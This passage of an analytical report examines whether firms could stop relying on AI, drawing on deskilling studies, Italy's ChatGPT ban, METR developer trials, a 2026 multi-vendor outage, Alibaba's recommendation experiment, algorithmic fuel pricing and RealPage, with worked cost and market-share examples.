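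The ratio also leaves out speed and staff numbers. The bank's 30 loan officers could decide 315 applications a day if each took 40 minutes. If they were out of practice and needed 50 minutes, they would manage 252. If ten of them then left, the remaining 20 would manage 168, even if every decision was as accurate as before. The number of acceptable unassisted decisions per day reflects accuracy, speed and staff numbers, and the firm can compare it directly with the number it has to make.

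van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, object to treating every decline as a failure. Doctors who practise one part of a task less may put more effort into others, such as inspecting blind spots. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule practice without it. The objection is fair as far as everyday quality goes. For revocability, though, a firm still has to know what its staff can do alone, even if they have put the time they saved to good use.

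### The cost of withholding a useful tool

Testing doctors with the AI turned off means examining some patients without help that might have improved their colonoscopies. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which combined 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients, estimated that the device used in Poland raises detection by 26% and the one used in Norway by 15%. At the detection rates seen in Poland after the AI was adopted, turning it off for 100 patients means finding adenomas in about three fewer of them.

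It is less clear whether those three patients come to harm. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using it, because the evidence on long-term outcomes was too weak. The Polish researchers considered the trial ethical because colonoscopy with and without AI were both part of routine practice. That argument is reasonable while the benefit is uncertain, but it would weaken if trials showed that the AI saves lives.

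Turning the AI off to test staff is harder to justify in breast screening. In a Swedish trial described by Sánchez, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. A clinic that turned the AI off for 1,000 women could expect to find one or two fewer cancers. It could instead test its staff on old scans with known outcomes, at no risk to current patients.

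The harm to patients from turning the AI off also depends on who performs the colonoscopy. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already had high detection rates, AI did not significantly raise the overall rate but did help junior endoscopists. Withholding it would therefore do patients little harm when the endoscopist is an expert and more when the endoscopist is a junior, but hospitals know least about how well juniors perform without it.

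For the insurer, the downside of unassisted claims is mostly extra expense and some wrong decisions. If each one costs €20 more in staff time and errors, 500 a year cost an extra €10,000. Customers can also be harmed, since a handler working alone may wrongly reject a valid claim. The insurer can reduce that risk by having handlers record their decision first, then showing them the model's recommendation before the decision takes effect. The recorded decision measures their unassisted judgement, and the customer still benefits from the model.

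This protection may affect the measurement. Budzyń and colleagues cite a breast-scan experiment in which doctors detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Claims handlers who know the model will check their work might also be less careful, and score worse than they would if the model were gone. The insurer could estimate this effect by skipping the check on a small random share of low-value claims, where mistakes are cheap to correct.

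## Software developers and office workers without AI

The insurer's test takes the model away from its claims handlers one claim at a time, whereas Italy blocked ChatGPT for the whole country in 2023. Its data protection authority imposed the ban on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted it at the end of the month. Many software developers work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and logs every change, so economists could compare what Italians produced before and after.

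### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries without a ban. The share of developers who published a release (a version of a program ready for others to install) on a given day fell by about 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in Austria and France, a difference of 1.2 points, or half the average of 2.4%. The method assumes that, without the ban, output in Italy would have changed as it did in Austria and France. That assumption fails if something else changed only in Italy that week, such as people leaving early for Easter.

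The halving was limited to releases, which are rare, and to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these users' output did not change significantly, and users without an affiliation showed no effect. A team also loses very little by delaying a release for a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably spent the time getting around the ban, since Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location.

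A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted a much wider range of work than releases. It also classed users who had joined GitHub before 2017 as experienced. Over the four working days after the ban, overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

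On an average day, about 2% of experienced users closed an issue, usually a reported bug or a request. The ban lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that experienced developers lost productivity on routine work.

Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because it often misled them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and a beginner who cannot spot a wrong answer may build on it for hours. Models have improved greatly since, so a firm that switched off its AI today could not count on the same benefit.

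*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. It compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, including the whole ban, and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. Beginners' productivity depended on it most. Both results could be right, because the beginners' gain in the 2024 paper was already shrinking by the end of the first week. Beginners might save time at first by not chasing wrong answers, then run into problems they can't solve alone. For a firm considering reversion, the result for the full four-week ban is more useful, although a longer period leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the comparison.

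Almost any firm could bear a loss of 6.4% for a month, but this figure is weak evidence of how much firms depend on AI today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. They lost a chat window that answered questions, whereas the Pentagon developers who lost Claude Code had built automated workflows with it.

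### Tasks that developers won't do by hand

More recent evidence comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. AI made them slower. In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and submitted over 800 tasks.

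| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If the −18% figure is right, the same tasks take about 22% longer without AI. But both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand.

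Holding back tasks hides the ones that matter most for reversion. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, while the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits all ten, they take 65 hours without AI and 42.5 with it, so working by hand takes 53% longer. If she holds back the tenth, the totals are 45 and 40.5 hours, and the difference falls to 11%. A firm that switched off its AI would still have to do the tenth task or tell a customer that it could not.

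Randomisation doesn't correct for this selection, because it happens only after developers have chosen which tasks to submit. Developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR had prohibited AI, and one finished none of them. METR believes that the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error, but the developers missing from the study are likely to be the heaviest users of AI.

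Other problems make the direction of the error less certain. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to report how long a task had taken. Some also said they wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the resulting software may differ even when a task takes the same time with and without AI.

### Unwillingness and inability

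Most of these developers had programmed for years before AI could help them, so probably few had forgotten how to work without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This is a complaint about effort, and it implies that the developer could still do the work.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes people who were less sure of their ability. A junior developer who had long copied code to and from a language model described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A biology and brain engineering student said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, did not think she could, and had little wish to learn.

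A firm can offer more pay to staff who are unwilling to work without AI, or it can insist and risk their resigning. It has to train or replace staff who are unable to, and in the meantime their work contains mistakes.

The extra pay someone needs to do a task without AI would be a useful measure of their unwillingness. To find it, the firm could ask each developer for the lowest hourly bonus they would accept, then draw a bonus at random. If the drawn bonus is at least as high as the developer's figure, they do the task without AI and receive the drawn amount. Otherwise they use AI as usual. Developers gain nothing by exaggerating, because their answer affects whether they get the bonus but not its size.

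The firm then checks the work. One developer might ask for €40 an hour and correctly fix eight bugs out of ten, while another asks for nothing and fixes two. A retention ratio based only on volunteers would leave out the first developer, who is able but unwilling, and a survey of attitudes would not show that the second, though willing, lacks the skill.

If tasks take 22% longer without AI and developers want 20% more per hour to work without it, the labour cost of each task rises by 46%. Developers can demand a larger raise if their firm alone gives up AI than if every firm does, because they can move to a rival that kept it.

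METR could not measure this bonus because it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the two trials, while the tools were also improving. It believes better tools were the main reason for the reluctance and lower pay a smaller one. Randomly assigning developers different pay rates in the same month would separate the two effects. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.

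### Losing help that people expected

People who lose AI suddenly may do worse than people who never had it, even if they have lost no skill. A laboratory experiment in 2026 tested this on 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest. One group worked without AI and another had ChatGPT throughout. The researchers promised ChatGPT to a third group, then told them that a technical fault had made it unavailable. All three groups did timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks based on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study.

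In preliminary results, students who had ChatGPT did better at mathematics, but verbal scores did not differ between the groups. Students who had expected ChatGPT and lost it wrote significantly less than students who had never expected it, and took longer. Students were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain this. They may have planned their work around having ChatGPT, or resented the broken promise. Each group had only about 24 students, so the result needs repeating before a firm relies on it.

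The researchers then offered everyone a supposedly advanced AI model to improve their answers, without saying that the model's answers were wrong. The students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept the wrong answers. If office workers react the same way, they will be least careful with AI just after an outage ends, which is also when a restarted system most needs checking. A firm could have a second person review the first hour of AI output after service returns.

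The experiment lasted one sitting, whereas Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and write down each time they wanted one. Six were students, and the others included a DJ and a private English teacher. They put off some tasks and dropped others. Several accepted lower standards, including a student who decided that her emails to her professor did not need perfect English. They also underestimated how long work would take, and one rearranged her schedule or worked overtime as a result.

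Some of the effects were welcome. Participants said they understood their work better and felt that it belonged to them. At first they were reluctant to ask colleagues for help for fear of being a nuisance, but some then found people more helpful than the model.

The participants could postpone work because they knew the pause would last only four days. The study did not measure how much they produced and had no comparison group. It also had METR's selection problem on a smaller scale, since the student who had never coded without ChatGPT said she would not have joined if an assignment had been due that week.

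### Three outages on one morning

Firms that worry about losing their AI model usually arrange a second supplier rather than practise working without AI. That arrangement failed for some of them on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called the simultaneous faults unusual.

The times below combine those in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI runs Grok.

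| Service | Fault began (Pacific Time) | Fault ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | about 6:30 | about 10:00 | Outage at a Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:15 or 9:55 (reports differ) | Routing error, fixed at 8:17, then further errors |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for at least 34 minutes, and possibly for an hour and a half, though not every request failed. Users of Google's Gemini also reported trouble, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no confirmation from Google, so a firm with Gemini as its second supplier may still have had a working service.

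Nobody has shown that the faults had a common cause. Some suspected SpaceX because Anthropic rents computing power from it. SpaceX had struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others and rented it to Anthropic, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic had not said whether its own fault was connected. A customer who bought Claude as protection against a failure of Grok, or the reverse, could easily have been unaware that both relied on SpaceX for computing power.

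Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives figures for judging how unusual the coincidence was. Over 90 days, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If their faults were independent, the time both were down would average 0.36% × 0.6% of the total, or just under three minutes in 90 days. The overlap on 3 September was at least ten times as long, but the same average could result from years with no overlap followed by one long one. If each outage lasted two hours, independent faults would still coincide about once every five years.

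Outages can also coincide without a shared data centre. Suppliers may be more likely to fail at busy times, which are much the same for all of them. Users who lose one service may also switch to another all at once and overload it. ITPro reports speculation that this happened to ChatGPT when people could not reach Claude or Grok. OpenAI instead attributed the problem to a routing error, but the risk is real for any supplier that thousands of firms have chosen as their backup.

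The second supplier is still worth having. A firm that relied on Claude's website alone would have lost about 13 hours in those 90 days, while one that could switch to ChatGPT would have lost perhaps an hour or two. But switching takes preparation. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, IDC analyst Johnny Yu said that, as far as he knew, logins and the state of a conversation do not carry over to another model. The article recommends designing a fallback in advance, whether another model, a reduced service or manual work, and testing it.

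Buying a product that offers several models doesn't remove the risk either. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor, which offers several, still had problems that morning and blamed them on Grok and Claude. A firm should therefore ask each supplier which data centres and login services it depends on, and record the minutes when neither its main model nor its backup worked. The suppliers' answers may be incomplete. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot assess shared risks when suppliers do not explain their failures.

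An outage of an hour and a half doesn't test whether staff could manage without AI, because most office work can wait that long. The bank could let loan applications queue, but it would need loan officers if both suppliers were down for a week.

### The supply of future experts

A firm whose current staff can all work without AI will still lose that ability as they retire, unless it trains new staff to work without it too. Junior employees have traditionally learned by doing simple work under supervision, and AI takes over that work first.

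Payroll data collected in *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) suggest that fewer young people are getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in these occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The paper also reports that in May 2026 the job site Indeed carried 7.5% fewer entry-level advertisements than a year before, and 14.7% more senior ones.

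AI may not be the main cause. The European Central Bank attributes the weak market for young workers in the euro area to a general slowdown, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers the role of language models limited. US employers also planned to hire slightly more graduates in 2026 than in 2025. The payroll figures are harder to explain by a general slowdown, because they compare people of the same age in different occupations. But they don't measure whether those who were hired are learning less.

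The evidence on learning is mixed. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up new programming languages 8.4% less while ChatGPT was unavailable, so ChatGPT seems to have helped people learn. But this measure would also count developers who used a new language through ChatGPT without understanding it. Bonabi and colleagues also describe a 2024 laboratory experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which students who used a language model became better at coding overall but improved little at finding and correcting errors. Developers most need that skill when AI is unavailable or wrong.

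Catrinescu simulates what could happen over several decades. The model adds junior and senior staff to earlier work by Caosun and Aral, in which a manager trades a worker's long-term skill for more output now. In the model, AI is good at tasks that rely on written knowledge, and it gradually takes over many tasks that depend on judgement acquired through practice. Juniors become seniors only by practising on work that AI does not yet cover, so they have fewer opportunities to practise each year.

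In the simulation, junior employment falls at first, and every version with a low point reaches it in 2027. Firms then hire juniors again, because juniors with AI can do tasks that used to need seniors, at a third of the cost. In the main version, juniors rise from 58% of staff to 66% by 2035. But few of them are becoming experts, and from 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs.

A firm's directors could see healthy output every year and not notice that the firm was losing its ability to revert. The simulated loss of output is 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Over the same years, the firm's capacity for work that AI does not cover falls by 41% to 79%. Reverting would require even more than that capacity, because the firm would also have to take back everything the AI had been doing.

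These figures are not reliable forecasts. The model assumes that people acquire judgement only through unassisted practice, so it is not evidence that they do. Catrinescu has no measured rate for how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge and calls it the least certain number in the model. The simulation matches the direction of the payroll gap, but so would other explanations. It also assumes that firms do nothing about the problem, although in the model a firm can keep producing experts if it deliberately gives juniors work that AI does not cover and makes them answerable for the results.

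Before AI, developers who got stuck searched or asked on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. It received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but only about 1,400 in July 2026. The old answers are still there, but they do not cover software that came out last year. According to the paper, a firm that stopped using AI now would send its developers back to a way of working that has already lost much of its support.

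A firm that notices the shortage late can lose all its staff who can work without AI before it has trained replacements. Suppose a software firm has 12 developers who can work without AI, would need eight of them if it had to stop using AI, and loses two a year. It stopped training juniors when it adopted AI. After three years it is down to six, notices the problem and starts training again. If training takes five years, the first new experts are ready in year eight, but the last of the original 12 left in year six. The firm could hire experienced people from competitors to cover the two-year gap, unless they had also stopped training juniors.

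## Sales and market share after an algorithm is withdrawn

A firm with enough skilled staff to take back decisions from an AI can still lose customers by doing so. If the car-parts wholesaler's staff set prices worse than the AI had, the garages it supplies would soon notice. Testing the staff could not show how many garages would leave, because that depends on what the garages care about and what competing wholesalers charge.

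### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

In 2019, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba came close to testing how withdrawing an algorithm affects sales. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 555,800 customers that ran for several hours on one ordinary summer day. For about half of the customers, chosen at random, the algorithm that recommends products on the homepage lost access to personal data such as age, past clicks and past purchases. It could still use data on products and sellers, so it mostly showed popular items. In effect, Alibaba went back to a simpler rule for these customers, although software still applied it.

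Without personal data, customers clicked on 1.1% of the recommended products they saw, down from 4.5%. The value of what they bought through the recommendations fell by 81%. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, the number of different products on the homepage dropped from 4 million to about 280,000. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through the recommendations, and leading sellers lost 79%.

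The 81% decline covers only these customers' purchases through the homepage recommendations. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the research, describes it as a decline in their purchases, which could be read as everything they bought. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looks at the same experiment and adds what people bought through the search bar. The table converts its figures so that average spending through both channels equals 100 when the algorithm has personal data.

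| Spending through | With personal data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage recommendations | 13 | 2 | −81% |
| Search | 87 | 93 | +6% |
| Both | 100 | 95 | −5% |

Recommendations brought in only 13% of this spending, and extra purchases through search replaced about half of what was lost there. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a rough 95% interval for the 5% fall runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 1%. The number of orders, which varies less than their value, fell by about 9%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 11%.

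Customers made up for bad recommendations mainly when they already knew what they wanted. The homepage showed them 91% fewer clothes, and they looked at 9% more clothes through search. In categories that had not interested them before, they did not search more when the recommendations disappeared. Furniture and groceries, which appeal to almost everyone, appeared on the homepage about four times as often, and customers also looked at 26% more of them through search. Losing recommendations would therefore probably hurt a shop less if its customers already know what they want than if it depends on suggesting things they had not thought of.

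Most tests of recommendation algorithms compare versions of similar quality, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so this experiment is unusually informative about losing an algorithm. But it is weak evidence about a permanent switch-off, because the pause lasted only a few hours. Customers did not have time to get used to shopping elsewhere, and Alibaba did not have time to improve its search. Yuan and colleagues warn against extending the results to longer periods or to competition between platforms.

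The test also relied on the rest of Alibaba staying as it was. Nearly all of the platform's hundreds of millions of buyers still had personalised recommendations, and their purchases helped to determine which products counted as popular. If Alibaba had removed personal data for everyone, the list of popular products would gradually have changed too, for better or worse.

Whether a firm can bear a 5% fall in sales depends on its margins. Suppose a retailer with €100 of sales has €20 left after paying for the goods, and its fixed costs are €17. It would survive a 5% fall in sales, but the fall would take €1 from the €20 and cut its profit by a third, from €3 to €2.

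### One firm alone or five together

A hypothetical market shows how much a firm's survival can depend on its competitors. Five equal firms each hold 20% of sales. They charge 100 for a product that costs them 75 per unit, and each has an own-price elasticity of −4, meaning that a 1% price rise reduces a firm's sales by about 4%. One firm then stops using AI, which raises its unit cost by 5, and it passes the increase on by raising its price to 105.

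Economists often use a logit model for this kind of problem. Each firm has a weight that falls as its price rises, and its market share is its weight divided by the sum of all five weights. This version has no outside option, so every customer buys from one of the five firms. The calculation has four steps:

1. In the logit model, elasticity equals −a × price × (1 − share), where a measures how sensitive customers are to price. Here −a × 100 × 0.8 = −4, so a is 0.05.
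2. A price rise of 5 multiplies the firm's weight by e^(−0.05 × 5), or 0.779. If every firm started with a weight of 1, the other four still have 1 each.
3. The firm's new share is 0.779 ÷ (0.779 + 4), or 16.3%.
4. The firm still earns 25 on each unit. For every 100 units sold in the whole market, its contribution (sales revenue minus unit costs) falls from 20 × 25 = 500 to 16.3 × 25, or about 407.

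With fixed costs of 450, the firm goes from a profit of 50 to a loss of 43. No price would let it cover those costs. If it keeps its price at 100 and absorbs the extra cost, its contribution is 400. At its best price, about 104, its contribution is 408.

If all five firms give up AI, every weight falls by the same factor, so every share stays at 20%. Each firm still makes a contribution of 500 and a profit of 50. Customers bear the whole cost because every firm now charges 105.

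The result for a firm acting alone depends heavily on elasticity, which is how readily customers switch. The table varies only elasticity and keeps the original price and cost fixed.

| Own-price elasticity | Share after reverting alone | Contribution | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 18.1% | 452 | 2 |
| −3 | 17.2% | 429 | −21 |
| −4 | 16.3% | 407 | −43 |
| −6 | 14.7% | 367 | −83 |
| −8 | 13.2% | 329 | −121 |

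The firm survives alone only if elasticity is no stronger than about −2. The wholesaler's garages compare prices daily, so they are probably nearer the bottom of the table.

Firms that revert can still lose money even when most of the five do so. At an elasticity of −4, if three firms revert, each of them loses 1. If four revert, each makes 23, but the one firm that keeps its AI has 24.3% of the market and a contribution of 608, compared with 500 if it joined the others. Each firm would therefore prefer to keep its AI while the others revert, so a joint switch-off would probably need a law or some other way to hold firms to it.

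The joint case also assumes that customers buy as much at 105 as they did at 100. If they buy less, the firms share a smaller market. Each can lose 10% of its sales before its contribution falls to 450. A 5% price rise would cause that loss if the elasticity of market demand were about −2. Demand for brake discs is probably much less sensitive than that, since a car with worn brakes needs new ones, but demand for weekend hotel breaks might not be.

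Slower service reduces a firm's market share in the same way as a higher price. If an insurer keeps its premiums unchanged but takes two days to quote, and customers would pay 5 to avoid the wait, its share also falls to 16.3%.

### German fuel stations

In the five-firm market, AI makes firms cheaper to run. Pricing software can also raise profits by weakening competition, which changes what a firm loses by giving it up. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. The software is well suited to selling fuel because stations often change their prices several times a day. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations used the same supplier, a2i Systems.

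Nobody outside the companies knew which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden, lasting changes in the pricing patterns typical of such software. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software became widely available. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that do not, for instance by having better managers. The researchers therefore used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a particular station.

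Assad's working-paper version found that adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only where a station had competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. A later version quoted by Harrington found that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted it.

Suppose two stations each earned 8 cents a litre before the software and about 10.2 cents once both had it. If one of them gave it up and the effect reversed, both would go back to 8 cents, so the station that kept its software would lose as much per litre as the one that gave it up. In the five-firm market, by contrast, competitors gain customers from the firm that reverts.

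If both stations gave up the software, they would lose the extra 2.2 cents of margin and drivers would get cheaper fuel, whereas the five firms lose nothing when they all revert. The stations would probably survive, since they managed on 8 cents before 2017, but an owner who later bought one with a loan based on the higher margin might not.

### Rent-setting software

US restrictions on rent-setting software look like a case of competitors switching off an algorithm together, because they apply to many competing landlords at once. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords to help them keep rents high. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent, and to train its models on such data only if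 the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts.

In 2024, San Francisco banned the sale and use of rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data. A 2025 New York State law covers software that pools information from two or more landlords to recommend rents.

These measures restrict the data that pricing software can use, but landlords can still delegate pricing to it. A landlord in San Francisco or New York can still let software set every rent from the landlord's own records, and RealPage's customers elsewhere can keep the product with different data. No landlord has to find someone who can set rents. The restrictions are therefore closer to what Alibaba did, because the software stays in use with less information.

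No published study seems to have examined what happened to rents, vacancies or landlords' profits after the restrictions. A researcher could compare buildings in San Francisco with similar ones in nearby cities without a ban, but if large landlords use one system for all their buildings, a change made for San Francisco might have affected the other cities too. Even a good study would only measure what landlords lose by giving up their competitors' data, not what they would lose by having people set rents again.

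### Effects that may not reverse

The German study measured the effect of stations adopting pricing software, and the effect of removing it could be quite different. Before 2017, a manager might never have tried raising prices and waiting for the station across the road to follow. After several years of watching the software, both managers know this can work and might keep doing it by hand, which would keep margins high after the software was gone. Margins could instead fall below their old level if the people who used to set prices had left and their replacements started a price war.

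A recent experiment shows that removing a change to an algorithm does not necessarily remove its effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform to get people to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the campaign made randomly chosen users more likely to see videos of celebrities telling them to rest. During the campaign week, their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, although both were supposed to fall or stay the same.

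Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommendation algorithm had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and could not detect this, because people cannot respond to videos they never see. The campaign produced those responses, and the algorithm then recommended more similar content.

This was a temporary addition to a recommendation system that kept running, so it is only indirect evidence about switching one off. But it does suggest a problem with short tests. If a shop turns off its recommendations for a week, the algorithm may learn from what customers buy in the meantime and work better or worse when it is turned back on. Comparing the week before with the week after would mix this change with the effect of the switch-off. Randomly choosing which customers lose the recommendations, and following both groups for some time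 afterwards, would help to separate the two.

### The case that firms never go back

The five-firm market assumes that a firm wants to give up AI and asks whether it can. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, argue that under certain conditions a firm will never want to. Their model compares the risk-adjusted cost of having a person or an AI system do a task:

cost + λ × risk

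where λ is how much the firm cares about risk. The risk includes mistakes, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. The firm gives the whole task to whichever option has the lower total.

Suppose a bank pays €20 to have a loan officer assess an application, and the officer's mistakes add a risk of 2. An AI system costs €5 but has a risk of 20. With λ at €1 per unit of risk, the totals are €22 and €25, so the loan officer keeps the work. If better software then cuts the AI's risk to 12, its total falls to €17 and it takes over every application. In the model, this switch happens all at once because the firm always picks the option with the lower total.

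If the loan officer's total cost stays at €22 and the AI's never rises above €17, the AI is cheaper on every later date and the bank never goes back to the officer. This result follows almost directly from four assumptions: the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, the human's stays fixed, rules and other constraints do not change, and switching costs nothing. Banerjee and Singh say that the irreversibility is "not absolute" and that new regulation, better-trained staff or greater AI risk could bring people back.

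Switching is free in the model, so the bank could return to loan officers at any time without losing any work. It has complete effective revocability but never uses it. The model therefore explains why a firm may not want to go back, but it does not cover firms that want to go back and cannot.

Real firms can end up in that second position if AI gets more expensive. Suppose the vendor raises its fee, bringing the AI's total cost to €27 per application. Going back to loan officers would save the bank €5 per application, or €250,000 a year on 50,000 applications. But if the bank has let its loan officers go and rebuilding the team would cost €1.5 million, it would need six years of savings to recover that cost. Many banks would pay the higher fee instead. A vendor that knew this could charge them more, while a bank that still had its loan officers could credibly threaten to leave.

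The paper also analyzes competition between people and AI systems for a task, where training or development can lower either side's costs. It finds that the incentive to improve is strongest when their costs are close and weak once one side is far ahead. So a firm would have little reason to train its people when the AI had a large lead, even though rebuilding their skills might take longest at that point.

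Banerjee and Singh also consider a rule that people must do a minimum share of the work. If AI is cheaper, the firm uses people for exactly that share. With a 10% minimum, the bank's average cost in the original example is 0.1 × €22 + 0.9 × €17, or €17.50, compared with €17 for AI alone. The rule raises the bank's cost by about 3% and keeps some of its loan officers in practice. If the rule applies to all banks and they have similar costs, none of them loses customers by following it.

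Finally, in the model a completed task has the same benefit whoever does it, which rules out customers who prefer to deal with a person. If applicants would pay €6 more for a decision by a loan officer, the officer effectively costs the bank €16, less than the AI's €17. The bank would then go back to people, even though AI was cheaper before counting the extra €6.

### Surviving a switch-off alone

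Firms in real markets have several ways to survive a cost that the firm in the invented market cannot. The simplest is to have spare profit. If the invented firm had fixed costs of 400 instead of 450, it would still make a profit of 7 if it alone gave up AI. A firm with an old, paid-off warehouse may have spare profit when a newer competitor with large debts does not.

Loyal customers also help a firm that reverts. Suppose half of each firm's customers never compare prices and the other half behave as before. The firm that reverts keeps the 10 of its 20 units that it sells to loyal customers, and sells 8.15 to customers who compare. Its contribution is 454, so it just survives. The wholesaler might have loyal customers among garages that value its deliveries or need credit, even if most garages look only at the price.

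Some customers may also value human service enough to pay part of its cost. If everyone in the five-firm market valued dealing with a person at 3, the price rise of 5 would affect demand like a rise of 2. The firm's share would fall to 18.4% and its profit to 11. It would break even if customers valued human service at about 2.4. Customers might value it that much for funerals, private banking or complicated insurance claims. This is unlikely for brake discs, because the garage never learns who chose the price.

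Regulation can make competing firms switch off their algorithms together, instead of one firm doing so alone. If a law required every insurer to have people make a certain decision, an insurer that had kept its underwriters would have an advantage over one that had not. Foreign competitors or a new kind of firm not covered by the law could still undercut them all.

None of these examples shows how common such protection is. The Alibaba experiment gives the optimistic view some support, because customers replaced about half of their lost purchases by searching, and experienced customers adapted better. But they had only a few hours to leave, and staying on the same app was easiest. Loyalty is harder to rely on over a year, since a garage that forgives one bad price list because it likes the driver may still change supplier after ten.

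Spare profit may not last either. If AI keeps getting cheaper, competition may push prices down towards the costs of firms that use it. A wholesaler that could afford to revert this year might be ruined by doing so in three years. Its competitors' price cuts would have reduced its spare profit, while the gap between its costs with and without AI would have grown. A firm therefore has to measure this layer more than once.

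### Measuring economic survival

A firm can estimate how much market share it would lose without the AI by first withdrawing it for some customers. The wholesaler could divide its market into 100 delivery areas, choose 10 at random and have people set the prices there for three months. If sales fall from 100 to 90 in those areas and rise from 100 to 102 in the others, the estimated loss is 12 out of an expected 102, or about 12%. If the wholesaler would otherwise have held 20% of the market in the 10 areas, and total sales by all firms there are unaffected, its share falls to about 17.6%.

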